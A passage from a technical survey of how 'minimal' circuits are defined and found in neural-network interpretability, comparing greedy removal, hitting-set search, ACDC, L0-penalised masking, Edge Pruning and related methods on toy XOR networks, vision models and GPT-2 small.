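If the empty circuit is unfaithful, each definition is at least as strict as the one before. Subset-minimality is the same requirement that the Boolean approach to causation places on a minimal sufficient condition.

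Hadad and colleagues illustrate the differences with a network of six nodes. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and its nodes compute

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

where ⊕ is XOR. The output is the XOR of all six. Any bit XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A node outside the circuit contributes 0. A circuit is faithful only if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs, and 16 of the 64 possible sets of nodes do so.

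| Form of minimality | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆} | 16 |
| Locally minimal | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | {v₁} | 1 |

The full network is quasi-minimal because without v₁ it would always output 0. It is not locally minimal, because removing v₆ does not change the output. Hadad and colleagues' example of a quasi-minimal circuit is the network without v₆, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes changes the output.

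Removing any one node from {v₁, v₂, v₃} causes errors. Removing v₁ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₁ = 0, and removing v₂ or v₃ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂. But removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is correct on every input, so the circuit is not subset-minimal. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal because its nodes together compute x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither does so alone. It is still twice as large as {v₁}, the only cardinally minimal circuit.

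Wang and colleagues' criterion would exclude only v₆ from this network, because removing any other node changes the output. It therefore accepts five nodes when one is enough. The criterion is even more permissive with the two duplicate chains. C₁ ∪ C₂ passes the test but is not even quasi-minimal, because no single removal breaks it.

Under the stricter definitions, either chain alone is minimal but the pair is not, which conflicts with completeness because completeness requires both. A researcher should keep both chains to list everything the model uses, but only one to find the smallest circuit that suffices. "Minimal" therefore describes a different circuit for each aim, and a published node count means little unless the researcher's aim is clear.

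### Removing nodes one at a time

The most common way to find a small circuit is greedy removal. The researcher starts with the full network, visits the nodes in a fixed order, often from the output backwards, and removes each one if the remaining circuit is still faithful. One pass takes one faithfulness check per node. A node that was needed early in the pass may become removable after later removals, so a more thorough version repeats the pass until no single node can be removed, which makes the circuit locally minimal.

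On the six-node network, greedy removal discards v₆ and stops. Removing any other node causes errors, whatever the order, so the procedure returns five nodes although v₁ alone would be enough. Because the surplus nodes come in cancelling pairs, the procedure can't get from the five-node circuit to v₁ by removing one node at a time.

This cannot happen if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding nodes to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass then returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the pass returns C, but some smaller circuit C′ inside C is also faithful. Take any node c in C but not in C′. The pass kept c because removing it from the circuit at that step would have left an unfaithful circuit. But the remaining circuit would have contained all of C′, so by monotonicity it would have been faithful, which is a contradiction.

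Suppose Wang and colleagues' test uses the same yes-or-no standard, so that v passes if, for some K, C∖K is faithful and C∖(K ∪ {v}) is not. Under monotonicity, a node then passes exactly when it belongs to at least one subset-minimal circuit inside C. If v passes, greedy removal starting from C∖K can never discard v, so it ends in a subset-minimal circuit that contains v. Conversely, any node of a subset-minimal circuit inside C passes, with K as the nodes of C outside that circuit. Wang and colleagues' test therefore allows the nodes of all these alternative circuits, much as a full list of Mackie's minimal sufficient conditions would include every alternative, whereas subset-minimality allows only one of the circuits at a time.

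Real circuits are often not monotonic. In the six-node network, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. The same happens with the indirect-object circuit. The naïve circuit is a subset of the full circuit but matches the model more closely, so with a fidelity threshold of 0.2, for example, the naïve circuit's 13 heads are faithful and the full circuit's 26 are not. Shi and colleagues also found that the faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit rises and falls as they delete more edges, and they mention the negative heads as an example of the mechanisms involved. A head that pushes against the correct answer can make a circuit less faithful when the heads that offset it are missing.

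Hadad and colleagues show that a stricter standard of faithfulness can restore monotonicity. They require the circuit to match the model on every input in some region, with every ablation value that the network could produce on inputs in a second region at least as large. If a researcher adds a node to a circuit that meets this standard, the node takes its true value instead of an ablated one. That true value was already among the ablation values covered by the standard, so the larger circuit also matches the model. Ablating with a single fixed value, such as zero, does not guarantee this, because restoring a node creates a combination of values that nobody has checked.

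The proof also requires that if one set of nodes can take certain values on one input, and another set can take certain values on another input, the network can produce both sets of values at once. This is a demanding assumption, because nodes that read the same residual stream tend to vary together.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be larger than necessary, as {v₂, v₄} is. Checking every possible circuit would find the smallest faithful one, but a network with n nodes has 2ⁿ of them. Hadad and colleagues offer a less direct method that works if faithfulness is monotonic. A blocking set is a set of nodes whose removal makes the full network unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one node from every blocking set. If it missed one, it would lie inside the network that remains after removing that set, so by monotonicity that network would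 be faithful, contradicting the definition of a blocking set. Conversely, a circuit with a node from every blocking set must be faithful, because otherwise the nodes outside it would form a blocking set that it misses. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set, the smallest set that contains a node from every blocking set.

Suppose the two duplicate chains are C₁ = {a, b} and C₂ = {c, d}. Disabling the model requires breaking both chains, so the smallest blocking sets are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. No single node belongs to all four, and the only pairs that contain a node from each are {a, b} and {c, d}. The method therefore recovers the two chains as the smallest circuits but gives no basis for choosing between them.

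In practice the search looks for blocking sets by testing all sets of one node, then two, then three. It then computes the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets it found. If that hitting set is faithful, it is a cardinally minimal circuit. If not, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, because a faithful circuit must hit all of those blocking sets.

| Procedure | Guarantee | Faithfulness checks for n nodes |
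|---|---|---|
| Halving search | Quasi-minimal | About log₂ n |
| One greedy pass | Subset-minimal if faithfulness is monotonic | n |
| Repeated greedy passes | Locally minimal | Up to n(n + 1)/2 |
| Hitting sets | Cardinally minimal if faithfulness is monotonic and the search runs to the end | Up to about 2ⁿ |

The halving search puts the nodes in order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is still faithful, the search removes more nodes, and if not, it removes fewer, until it finds a point where removing one more node makes the circuit unfaithful. For a million nodes this takes about 20 checks. But the guarantee is weak, since a quasi-minimal circuit needs only one essential node and may contain any number of useless ones.

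The strength of a guarantee also does not predict the circuit's size in a particular case. On the six-node network, a halving search that begins with v₁ returns all six nodes. One that begins with v₆ removes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together and ends with {v₁, v₂, v₃}. This is smaller than the five-node circuit from greedy removal because the search happened to remove a cancelling pair in one step.

### Results from small vision networks

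Hadad and colleagues tried these methods on four image-processing networks using a verifier, which is a program that can prove a property holds for every input in a region. Their first experiment compares two versions of greedy removal, both with zero ablation. One checks faithfulness on three images of the same class. The other proves that the circuit stays faithful under any sufficiently small change to the pixels of those images. The nodes are neurons in the handwritten-digit network and, in the other three, convolutional filters, each of which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image.

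| Network's task | Nodes | Circuit size, checked on images only | Share of these circuits that hold across the region | Circuit size, with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

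The sizes are averages, and the times are for a single circuit. Without proofs, the search takes less than a third of a second, but most of the circuits it finds fail to match the network for some barely visible pixel changes. The proven circuits match the network throughout that range of changes and are 2 to 26 percent larger. Some nodes that looked superfluous on three images were therefore necessary for nearby ones, and anyone who judges minimality from a few inputs may discard them.

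Guaranteeing faithfulness does not always require more neurons. In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues required circuits to stay faithful under a range of ablation values. For the digit network, these circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 under zero ablation and 19.2 under mean ablation. They were probably smaller because the ablation values came from slightly altered versions of the same image, which disturb the network less than zeros do. When the researchers allowed larger alterations, the average rose to 23.2.

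Only the last experiment by Hadad and colleagues combines the requirements on inputs and ablation values, as the monotonicity result requires. For each of 50 digit images, they searched 6,579 candidate sets of up to three neurons for blocking sets. The halving search finished first and left the largest circuits. Greedy removal took longer and found smaller ones, some of which matched the lower bound from the hitting sets and so were as small as possible. Some of the hitting sets were themselves faithful circuits.

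In one case, the search returned an empty circuit because the faithfulness threshold was so loose that the network's output stayed within it even with every neuron ablated. Hadad and colleagues excluded this result, but it satisfies the definition of cardinal minimality, since no circuit can be smaller. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest one that meets the researcher's standard of faithfulness, even if that standard is loose enough for an empty circuit to meet.

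These networks have at most 72 nodes, and each circuit explains the output for one to three images rather than for a whole task. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Their results show that the strong forms of minimality can be achieved in principle, but not yet for circuits like the one in GPT-2 small.

### Computational limits

Each faithfulness check can take a lot of computation. Proving a property of a network with piecewise-linear activations, the most common kind in these experiments, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The number of checks can also grow exponentially, and finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, although modern solvers can often do it in practice.

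Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied these limits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). Hadad and colleagues cite their work as evidence that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute. Adolfi and colleagues also introduced quasi-minimality, a weaker goal that researchers can reach efficiently with the halving search. Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case, so they do not rule out quick answers for particular networks. But they suggest that no general procedure will find the smallest circuit efficiently in every large model, and that researchers who call a circuit minimal will usually mean one of the weaker forms.

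### Many circuits, equally valid

Unlimited computing power would not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could examine every circuit. One of these networks computes the XOR of two inputs with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each of its possible circuits on its own and found 85 that made no errors.

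That figure overstates how many circuits would pass a minimality requirement, because a perfect circuit may contain a smaller perfect circuit. In Hadad and colleagues' six-node example, 16 circuits are faithful, five of those are subset-minimal, and only one is cardinally minimal. But a unique smallest circuit is not guaranteed, as the two duplicate chains show. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether it should. One extra node seems a poor reason to dismiss a circuit that works in an entirely different way from the smaller one.

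For each perfect circuit, Méloux and colleagues counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, with one range of each neuron's activations standing for 0 and another for 1. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the components, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

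They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and, examining only its last few layers, found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, it can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has at least as many. This network is still much simpler than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that their findings may not carry over. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

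Some researchers may not mind having several explanations, because a circuit that lets people predict and control the model's behavior is useful whether or not it is the only one. Méloux and colleagues consider this position defensible if researchers state the purpose of the explanation. But accepting several explanations weakens a common reading of minimality, that the nodes left after pruning are *the* mechanism and the rest are superfluous, because a node missing from one minimal circuit may be essential to another.

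The 536 interpretations per circuit all share the same neurons but differ in how they group the neurons' values. No definition of minimality in this section can distinguish between them, because these definitions assume a fixed set of nodes and specify only which of them to keep.

Even cardinal minimality does not rule out this kind of surplus. If a network stores the four-valued quantity from the earlier example as a single node X, the only faithful circuit is {X}, and if it uses A and B, the only faithful circuit is {A, B}. Both circuits are cardinally minimal, although each distinguishes four states when two would be enough.

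## How automated discovery charges for size

Researchers can seldom prove that a circuit in a language model is minimal unless it is very small, so they usually rely on algorithms that trade size against fidelity. Each algorithm penalizes or limits the units it keeps, which may be edges, heads, neurons or weights, and counts every unit the same regardless of how much detail it carries.

### A threshold for each edge

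The ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) algorithm, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, penalizes a circuit for each edge it includes. The researcher supplies a computational graph, a set of task inputs, a corrupted version of each input and a threshold τ. For the indirect-object task, the corrupted version is a sentence with three unrelated names.

ACDC measures fidelity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Let D(H) be the average KL divergence between the full model's next-token predictions and those of a subgraph H, with every edge outside H carrying its value from the corrupted input. The algorithm has four steps:

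1. Start with the whole graph as H.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge e that enters the node, measure how much D(H) would rise if e carried its corrupted value.
4. If the rise is less than τ, remove e permanently. Otherwise keep it.

This rule penalizes each edge by τ. Removing an edge e changes the sum D(H) + τ|H| by D(H∖e) − D(H) − τ, which is negative exactly when D rises by less than τ. Every removal the rule allows therefore lowers the sum, and τ is how much fidelity an edge must contribute to be kept.

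The threshold applies to each removal separately, so it does not limit the total loss of fidelity. Thousands of removals can add up, even if each reduces fidelity by slightly less than τ. ACDC also makes only one pass and tests each edge against the edges that remain. In the model with two duplicate chains, it can remove whichever chain it reaches first without losing fidelity, after which the other becomes essential. Which chain survives therefore depends on the order of visits, and Conmy and colleagues report one task where the order did affect their results.

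On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On the indirect-object task, one run with the threshold τ = 0.0575 returned nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26, but missed both negative name mover heads. When ACDC uses the logit difference instead of KL divergence, removing a negative head improves the score, so ACDC removes it at any positive threshold. With KL divergence, ACDC recovers these heads, but only at a very low threshold that also admits many heads outside the published circuit.

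ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every removal at once. EAP ranks the edges by these estimates, and the researcher decides how many of the top edges to keep in the circuit.

### The price of a kept unit

Other methods search for the whole circuit at once by adding a size penalty to the quantity they minimize. The usual penalty comes from model compression. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, trained networks to minimize

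average loss + λ‖θ‖₀,

where ‖θ‖₀, the L₀ norm, is the number of weights that are not zero. AIC and BIC, two standard statistical criteria for choosing between models, correspond to particular values of λ.

Circuit discovery usually keeps the weights fixed and searches for a circuit C that minimizes D(C) + λ|C|, where |C| is the number of nodes or edges in C. If C* achieves the minimum, removing any set S of its units lowers the size penalty by λ|S|, so it must also raise D by at least λ|S|. Otherwise the smaller circuit would have a lower total. A single unit must therefore contribute at least λ to fidelity to be worth keeping. It also follows that no smaller circuit in the same graph is as faithful as C*.

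Greedy removal returns a five-node circuit on Hadad and colleagues' six-node network, but exactly minimizing D + λ|C| would give a smaller one. Here D is the share of inputs on which the circuit gives the wrong output, and |C| is the number of nodes in the circuit. The five-node circuit and {v₁} are both always correct, so their totals are 5λ and λ. The empty circuit always outputs 0 and is wrong half the time, so its total is 0.5. The minimum is therefore {v₁} when 0 < λ < 0.5 and the empty circuit when λ > 0.5.

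An exact search is impractical in a large network, so Louizos and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth approximation. Each unit gets a gate z between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probability that the gate is open. In circuit discovery, a gate of 1 usually passes the unit's normal activation, a gate of 0 passes its corrupted one, and values in between mix the two. The penalty becomes λ times the expected number of nonzero gates.

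The gates follow what Louizos and colleagues call a hard-concrete distribution. To sample one, the algorithm draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β),
z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constants γ and ζ lie slightly below 0 and slightly above 1, so the second line stretches s beyond that range and then clips it. As a result, many gates are exactly 0 or exactly 1, but the expected loss still changes smoothly with α, which training can adjust by gradient descent. The charge for a gate is λ times its probability of being non-zero:

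P(z ≠ 0) = σ(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)).

With γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and β = 0.5, a gate with log α = 0 counts as 0.77 of a unit. Lowering log α to −3 reduces that to 0.14.

The L₀ norm adds the same penalty for every nonzero value, regardless of its size. Louizos and colleagues present this as an advantage over penalties that shrink large weights, because the remaining weights keep their full size. In a circuit, a node therefore adds the same penalty whether it passes on one relevant distinction or a hundred irrelevant ones.

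### Edge Pruning: a target instead of a price

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applies hard-concrete masks to edges. The method, Edge Pruning, minimizes the KL divergence from the full model for a chosen level of sparsity. It lets the penalty on edges vary to reach a target size, whereas ACDC fixes the penalty and the size depends on it.

If s is the current share of edges removed and t is the target, the size penalty is

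λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Training adjusts the masks to lower the total loss, and raises λ₁ and λ₂ while s is below t. In a graph with |G| edges, keeping one more edge lowers s by 1/|G|, which adds about (λ₁ + 2λ₂(t − s)) / |G| to the loss. This penalty grows until training has removed enough edges. The target rises gradually during training. Because runs tend to stop a little short of it, Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting it above 1, which no circuit can reach.

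They found it hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node. An edge is kept only if its own mask and the mask of the node it comes from are both open. The node masks let training discard many edges at once, but the size penalty doesn't include them. Ten edges from one head therefore add the same penalty as ten edges from ten different heads, and nothing in the objective favours using fewer nodes.

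On the indirect-object task with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also exactly recovered the circuits in two transformers compiled from known programs. Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger than GPT-2 small, and found circuits that match the model's performance on a logic task with 0.04 percent of its 3.88 million edges, which still leaves about 1,550.

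### Pruning blocks, heads and neurons together

The methods above usually treat a head or an MLP layer as the smallest unit, though Edge Pruning and some versions of ACDC separate a head's inputs from its output. A layer with one useful neuron then stays in the circuit whole. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, address this by learning masks for components of several sizes in a single training run. In GPT-2 small, the masks cover:

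| Grain | Number of units |
|---|---|
| Attention blocks (all the heads in a layer) | 12 |
| Attention heads | 144 |
| MLP blocks | 12 |
| Attention neurons (64 per head) | 9,216 |
| MLP neurons (3,072 hidden and 768 output per layer) | 46,080 |

The method runs the model on a normal input and a corrupted one side by side. At each unit i, it passes on

mᵢ · (normal activation) + (1 − mᵢ) · (corrupted activation),

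where mᵢ is a hard-concrete mask. The masks are trained to minimize

D + λ Σᵢ P(mᵢ ≠ 0),

where D is again the KL divergence from the full model. After training, a unit stays if its mask is more likely than not to be open. A final rule then removes the children of every removed parent. If an MLP block goes, its 3,840 neurons go with it, even if some of their own masks were open.

The abstract mentions sparsity penalties specific to each grain, but the objective has only one λ. If every mask carried the same penalty, neurons would account for 99.7 percent of the initial total, and there would be little pressure to remove whole heads or blocks. In an appendix, Haider and colleagues explain that they rescale the penalty within each grain to lie between 0 and 1, and then rescale again across grains. λ is therefore the only adjustable weight, but the penalty for a single unit depends on how many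 units its grain contains.

They do not give the formula. If the five grains count equally, the penalty for each head is 64 times that for an attention neuron and 320 times that for an MLP neuron. The first ratio matches a rule from Louizos and colleagues, who penalize a gate shared by a group of weights in proportion to the size of the group. The second compares units that do not contain one another, so it depends entirely on the convention for weighting them. A head in GPT-2 small has as many weights as 128 MLP hidden neurons, so counting weights would give a ratio of 128 instead of 320. Neither of these two figures comes from the task or from evidence about what the model computes.

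On the indirect-object task, Haider and colleagues compare their circuit in GPT-2 small with one from Edge Pruning:

| Measure | Edge Pruning | Multi-granular node pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads pruned | 43.05% | 76.4% |
| MLP blocks pruned | 0% | 50% |
| Hidden MLP neurons pruned | 0% | 73.6% |
| Edges pruned | 94.77% | 93.73% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.169 | 0.466 |

Node pruning leaves 34 heads and Edge Pruning leaves 82, but node pruning's KL divergence is nearly three times as high, so the comparison doesn't show that it finds a smaller circuit at equal fidelity. Edge Pruning also leaves slightly fewer edges, so each method keeps fewer of the units it penalizes.

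Some of these figures also depend on how the researchers converted between nodes and edges. Edge Pruning does not list the nodes it removes, so Haider and colleagues counted a node as pruned only if it had lost all its connections. A head also had to keep its value stream, the information it copies between tokens, to count as part of the circuit. An MLP block with a single remaining edge therefore counts as fully kept, along with all its neurons, which a method without neuron nodes cannot remove individually. To count edges for their own method, they assumed that every node it kept was connected to every other node it could reach, which gives the highest possible edge count.

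The clearest evidence of surplus inside components comes from the paper's own circuit, which keeps six MLP blocks but removes 47 percent of the hidden neurons in them. A search over whole blocks would have kept all of those neurons. (The paper's introduction calls every MLP block essential for this task, which conflicts with the result that half of the blocks can be removed.) Searching over neurons splits some of the detail inside a component into separate parts that pruning can remove, as dividing the four-valued X into H and L does, but the remaining neurons keep all their values.

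Penalizing the number of nodes can leave unnecessary edges, and vice versa. In one experiment, Haider and colleagues pruned edges from a node circuit they had already found. This reduced the share of edges remaining from 6.6 to 2.9 percent with almost no change in KL divergence, but accuracy fell from 98.4 to 96.1 percent.

### Training a model to have smaller circuits

A size limit can also apply to the model itself, so that there is a smaller circuit to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. The idea is that a neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept across many other units.

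Their circuits are very fine-grained. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned masks that minimize the task loss plus a fixed penalty for every node kept, then adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a target loss.

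Circuits in the weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same pretraining loss, when both had to reach the same loss on the tasks. The sizes compared here are edge counts, although the pruning objective penalizes nodes. In a dense model nearly every weight is non-zero, so almost every possible edge between nodes is present. Part of the difference therefore comes from counting non-zero weights in a model trained to have few of them. But having fewer edges made it practical to trace some circuits in full.

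The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening quotation mark. One helps detect a quotation mark of either kind, and the other helps distinguish the two kinds, with a positive signal for double and a negative one for single. A head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the final token, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that these two neurons and the two attention channels have to the rest of the network.

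Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They also report that their pruning leaves a few nodes with negligible effect, which they removed by hand from the circuits they studied closely. There is a separate dispute about whether such small circuits are faithful enough to explain the model.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an existing model instead and adjusts it for one task at a time. The method looks for the circuit with the fewest edges, subject to two limits. Accuracy on the task may fall by at most 0.05, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, may rise by at most 5 percent. Each round has four steps:

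1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several intermediate activations.
2. Remove the lowest-ranked 30 percent.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
4. Accept the result if it stays within both limits. Otherwise restore the previous state and try a cut half as large, down to 5 percent.

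Senthil Kumar uses fixed limits because accuracy often stays flat through many rounds and then collapses after a single cut. With a penalty, the algorithm could accept that collapse if the cut removed enough edges, whereas a limit forces it to undo the cut.

The experiments cover four tasks and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model, condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average and at most 316. In the other two, they had about twice as many edges. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits than condensation did in 29 of the 32 combinations, by an average factor of 7.4, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights.

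Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. Eleven contained no smaller faithful circuit, so they are subset-minimal in Hadad and colleagues' terms. Seven of the other eight had one to three removable edges, and in the eighth the method kept 12 edges where 3 were enough. The eleven may still not be cardinally minimal, because a smaller faithful circuit could use edges outside them.

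On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, condensation left 24 heads, while a search of the unmodified model left 61 at similar accuracy. Seventeen of the 24 have a role in Wang and colleagues' account, including all three name movers but only five of the eight backup name movers. Senthil Kumar describes the result as sufficient for the task but not a reconstruction of the published circuit. When a method penalizes every edge and tests only the intact circuit, keeping heads that matter mainly after damage does little to improve the score.

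The edge count leaves out the adapter and the computation inside the remaining heads and MLP layers, so training could move computation from the edges to these uncounted parts. Some results suggest that the circuit still resembles the original mechanism. It chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5 percent of test examples, and in at least half the runs all of its edges were also in the larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the unmodified model. But the same edge can carry different information after the weights change, as Senthil Kumar acknowledges. In one test, swapping the signal that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to carry flipped the answer as predicted in 93 percent of cases in the condensed circuit and 64.5 percent in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit thus fits the published account better than the original model does, which is a reason to treat the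 circuit primarily as a description of the adapted model.

### Comparing circuits from different graphs

A size penalty compares subsets of a fixed list of units within one graph. It removes a unit that adds less to fidelity than the penalty λ for keeping it. This gives a researcher a reason to prefer {v₁} to the five-node circuit, but it doesn't help compare a circuit of heads with a circuit of neurons, because a penalty of λ per unit means something different in each graph.

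The earlier four-valued example shows how much this matters. In it, a network may store X as one node, as H and L, or as A and B. D is again the share of wrong outputs when ablated nodes take resampled values. The empty circuit has a total of 0.5 in every graph.

| Nodes | Smallest circuit without errors | Total cost | Best circuit when λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | {X} | λ | {X} |
| H and L | {H} | λ | {H} |
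| A and B | {A, B} | 2λ | Empty |

At λ = 0.3, the circuit includes the same function in the first two graphs but not in the third, because the penalty for A and B together is 0.6. (ACDC's rule with τ = 0.3 would keep both, since removing either one alone increases the error by 0.5.) Penalizing A and B half as much each as X would remove the discrepancy, but someone has to choose that ratio. Haider and colleagues' rescaling is one such choice, and penalizing by the number of weights is another.

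Even with an exchange rate, {X} and {A, B} would still distinguish four states where two are enough. The variable "X is at least 2" is not a unit in either graph, so no size penalty can lead the search to it. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem in a circuit that counts nested brackets. They sometimes treated several apparently redundant nodes as one rescaled node, and note that their pruning algorithm cannot do this. They also warn that such merging can hide differences in the information the nodes carry.

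Gao and colleagues' models also give some evidence that a smaller circuit need not have coarser units. In a separate test, they replaced every node's activation with one of two values and measured how much the task loss rose. Among models of the same total size, those allowed fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits, but the replacement generally harmed them more, although the results were noisy. One node in the bracket circuit takes three meaningful values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Reducing it to two would lose a distinction, but the size penalty is the same whether a node takes two values, three or a continuous range.

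## How the choice of nodes changes counts and verdicts

Penalizing a circuit's size, or saying how small it is, requires a fixed list of units. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, which is 18 percent of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues instead count pairs of head and token position. Each head works in the circuit at one position, such as the last token or the second mention of the repeated name, so the circuit uses 26 pairs. A 16-token sentence has 144 × 16 = 2,304 pairs, and 26 pairs are only 1.1 percent of that total.

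### Counts and percentages

The share changes again if the count includes the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues did not ablate, or the neurons inside each component. The last row of this table uses Haider and colleagues' method of counting neurons.

| Units counted | In the circuit | In the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of head and token position | 26 | 2,304 | 1.1% |
| Attention heads | 26 | 144 | 18.1% |
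| Heads and MLP layers | 38 | 156 | 24.4% |
| Neurons in heads and MLP layers | 47,744 | 55,296 | 86.3% |

All four rows describe the same published circuit.

Splitting nodes into finer parts tends to make a circuit look smaller as a percentage of the network and larger as a count. Suppose a circuit keeps k of n nodes, and a researcher then splits every node into m parts. If the task requires only a fraction r of the parts inside the kept nodes, the finer circuit has kmr parts out of nm. Its share is (k/n)r, which is never more than the original k/n. Its count is kmr, which is never less than k as long as the task requires at least one part of each kept node. If the researcher instead treats the whole network as one node, every working circuit has a size of one and a share of 100 percent.

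Neither number can rank descriptions at different grains, because each favours either coarse or fine descriptions. The pattern also depends on all nodes splitting into the same number of parts. In the table, the share rises from 24 to 86 percent between the last two rows because the circuit keeps every MLP layer, and an MLP layer has 60 times as many neurons as a head.

Counts and percentages can rank circuits differently even when the nodes are of the same kind, if the graphs differ in size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits among the edges between heads and MLP layers in the Pythia family of language models. Their circuits keep 4.4 percent of 80,581 edges (about 3,500) in Pythia-410m and 9.1 percent of 10,009 edges (about 900) in Pythia-1b, which has more parameters but fewer layers and heads. The Pythia-410m circuits are therefore about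 half the size of the Pythia-1b circuits by percentage but nearly four times the size by count. Makou and colleagues call the percentage "minimality".

Some automated methods fix the share of nodes they keep in advance, so that share carries no information about the task. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They searched for an indirect-object circuit in Llama-3.2-1B twice, keeping 371 of 528 heads and MLP layers in one search and 825,754 of 1,179,648 neurons in the other. Both shares are 70 percent because the researchers set the sparsity to 30 percent each time.

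Researchers can also change the nodes without splitting them, by choosing different units in the same layer. In an MLP layer, the nodes can be hidden neurons or output coordinates, which are the numbers the layer adds to the residual stream. On a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, even though a layer typically has four times as many hidden neurons. With a better method for estimating each unit's importance, about 200 hidden neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness.

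Arora and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. The network does nothing similar to the output coordinates. The hidden neurons are a different set of units, not a subdivision of the output coordinates, just as the high and low bits of the four-valued variable are a different coding from the XOR one. A low count can therefore come from units that happen to fit the computation. CircuitKIT lets the user choose either kind of unit, with output coordinates as the default, and calls both "neurons", so two neuron counts for the same model may be counts of different units.

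### Two nodes that cancel

Changing how finely a network is divided into nodes can also reverse the result of the minimality test. The post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives a small example. One node, A, performs the task by itself. Another always outputs −1, and a third always outputs +1. The network adds the three outputs. Ablation replaces a node's value with zero. The score F is 1 if the network's output is right and 0 if it is wrong.

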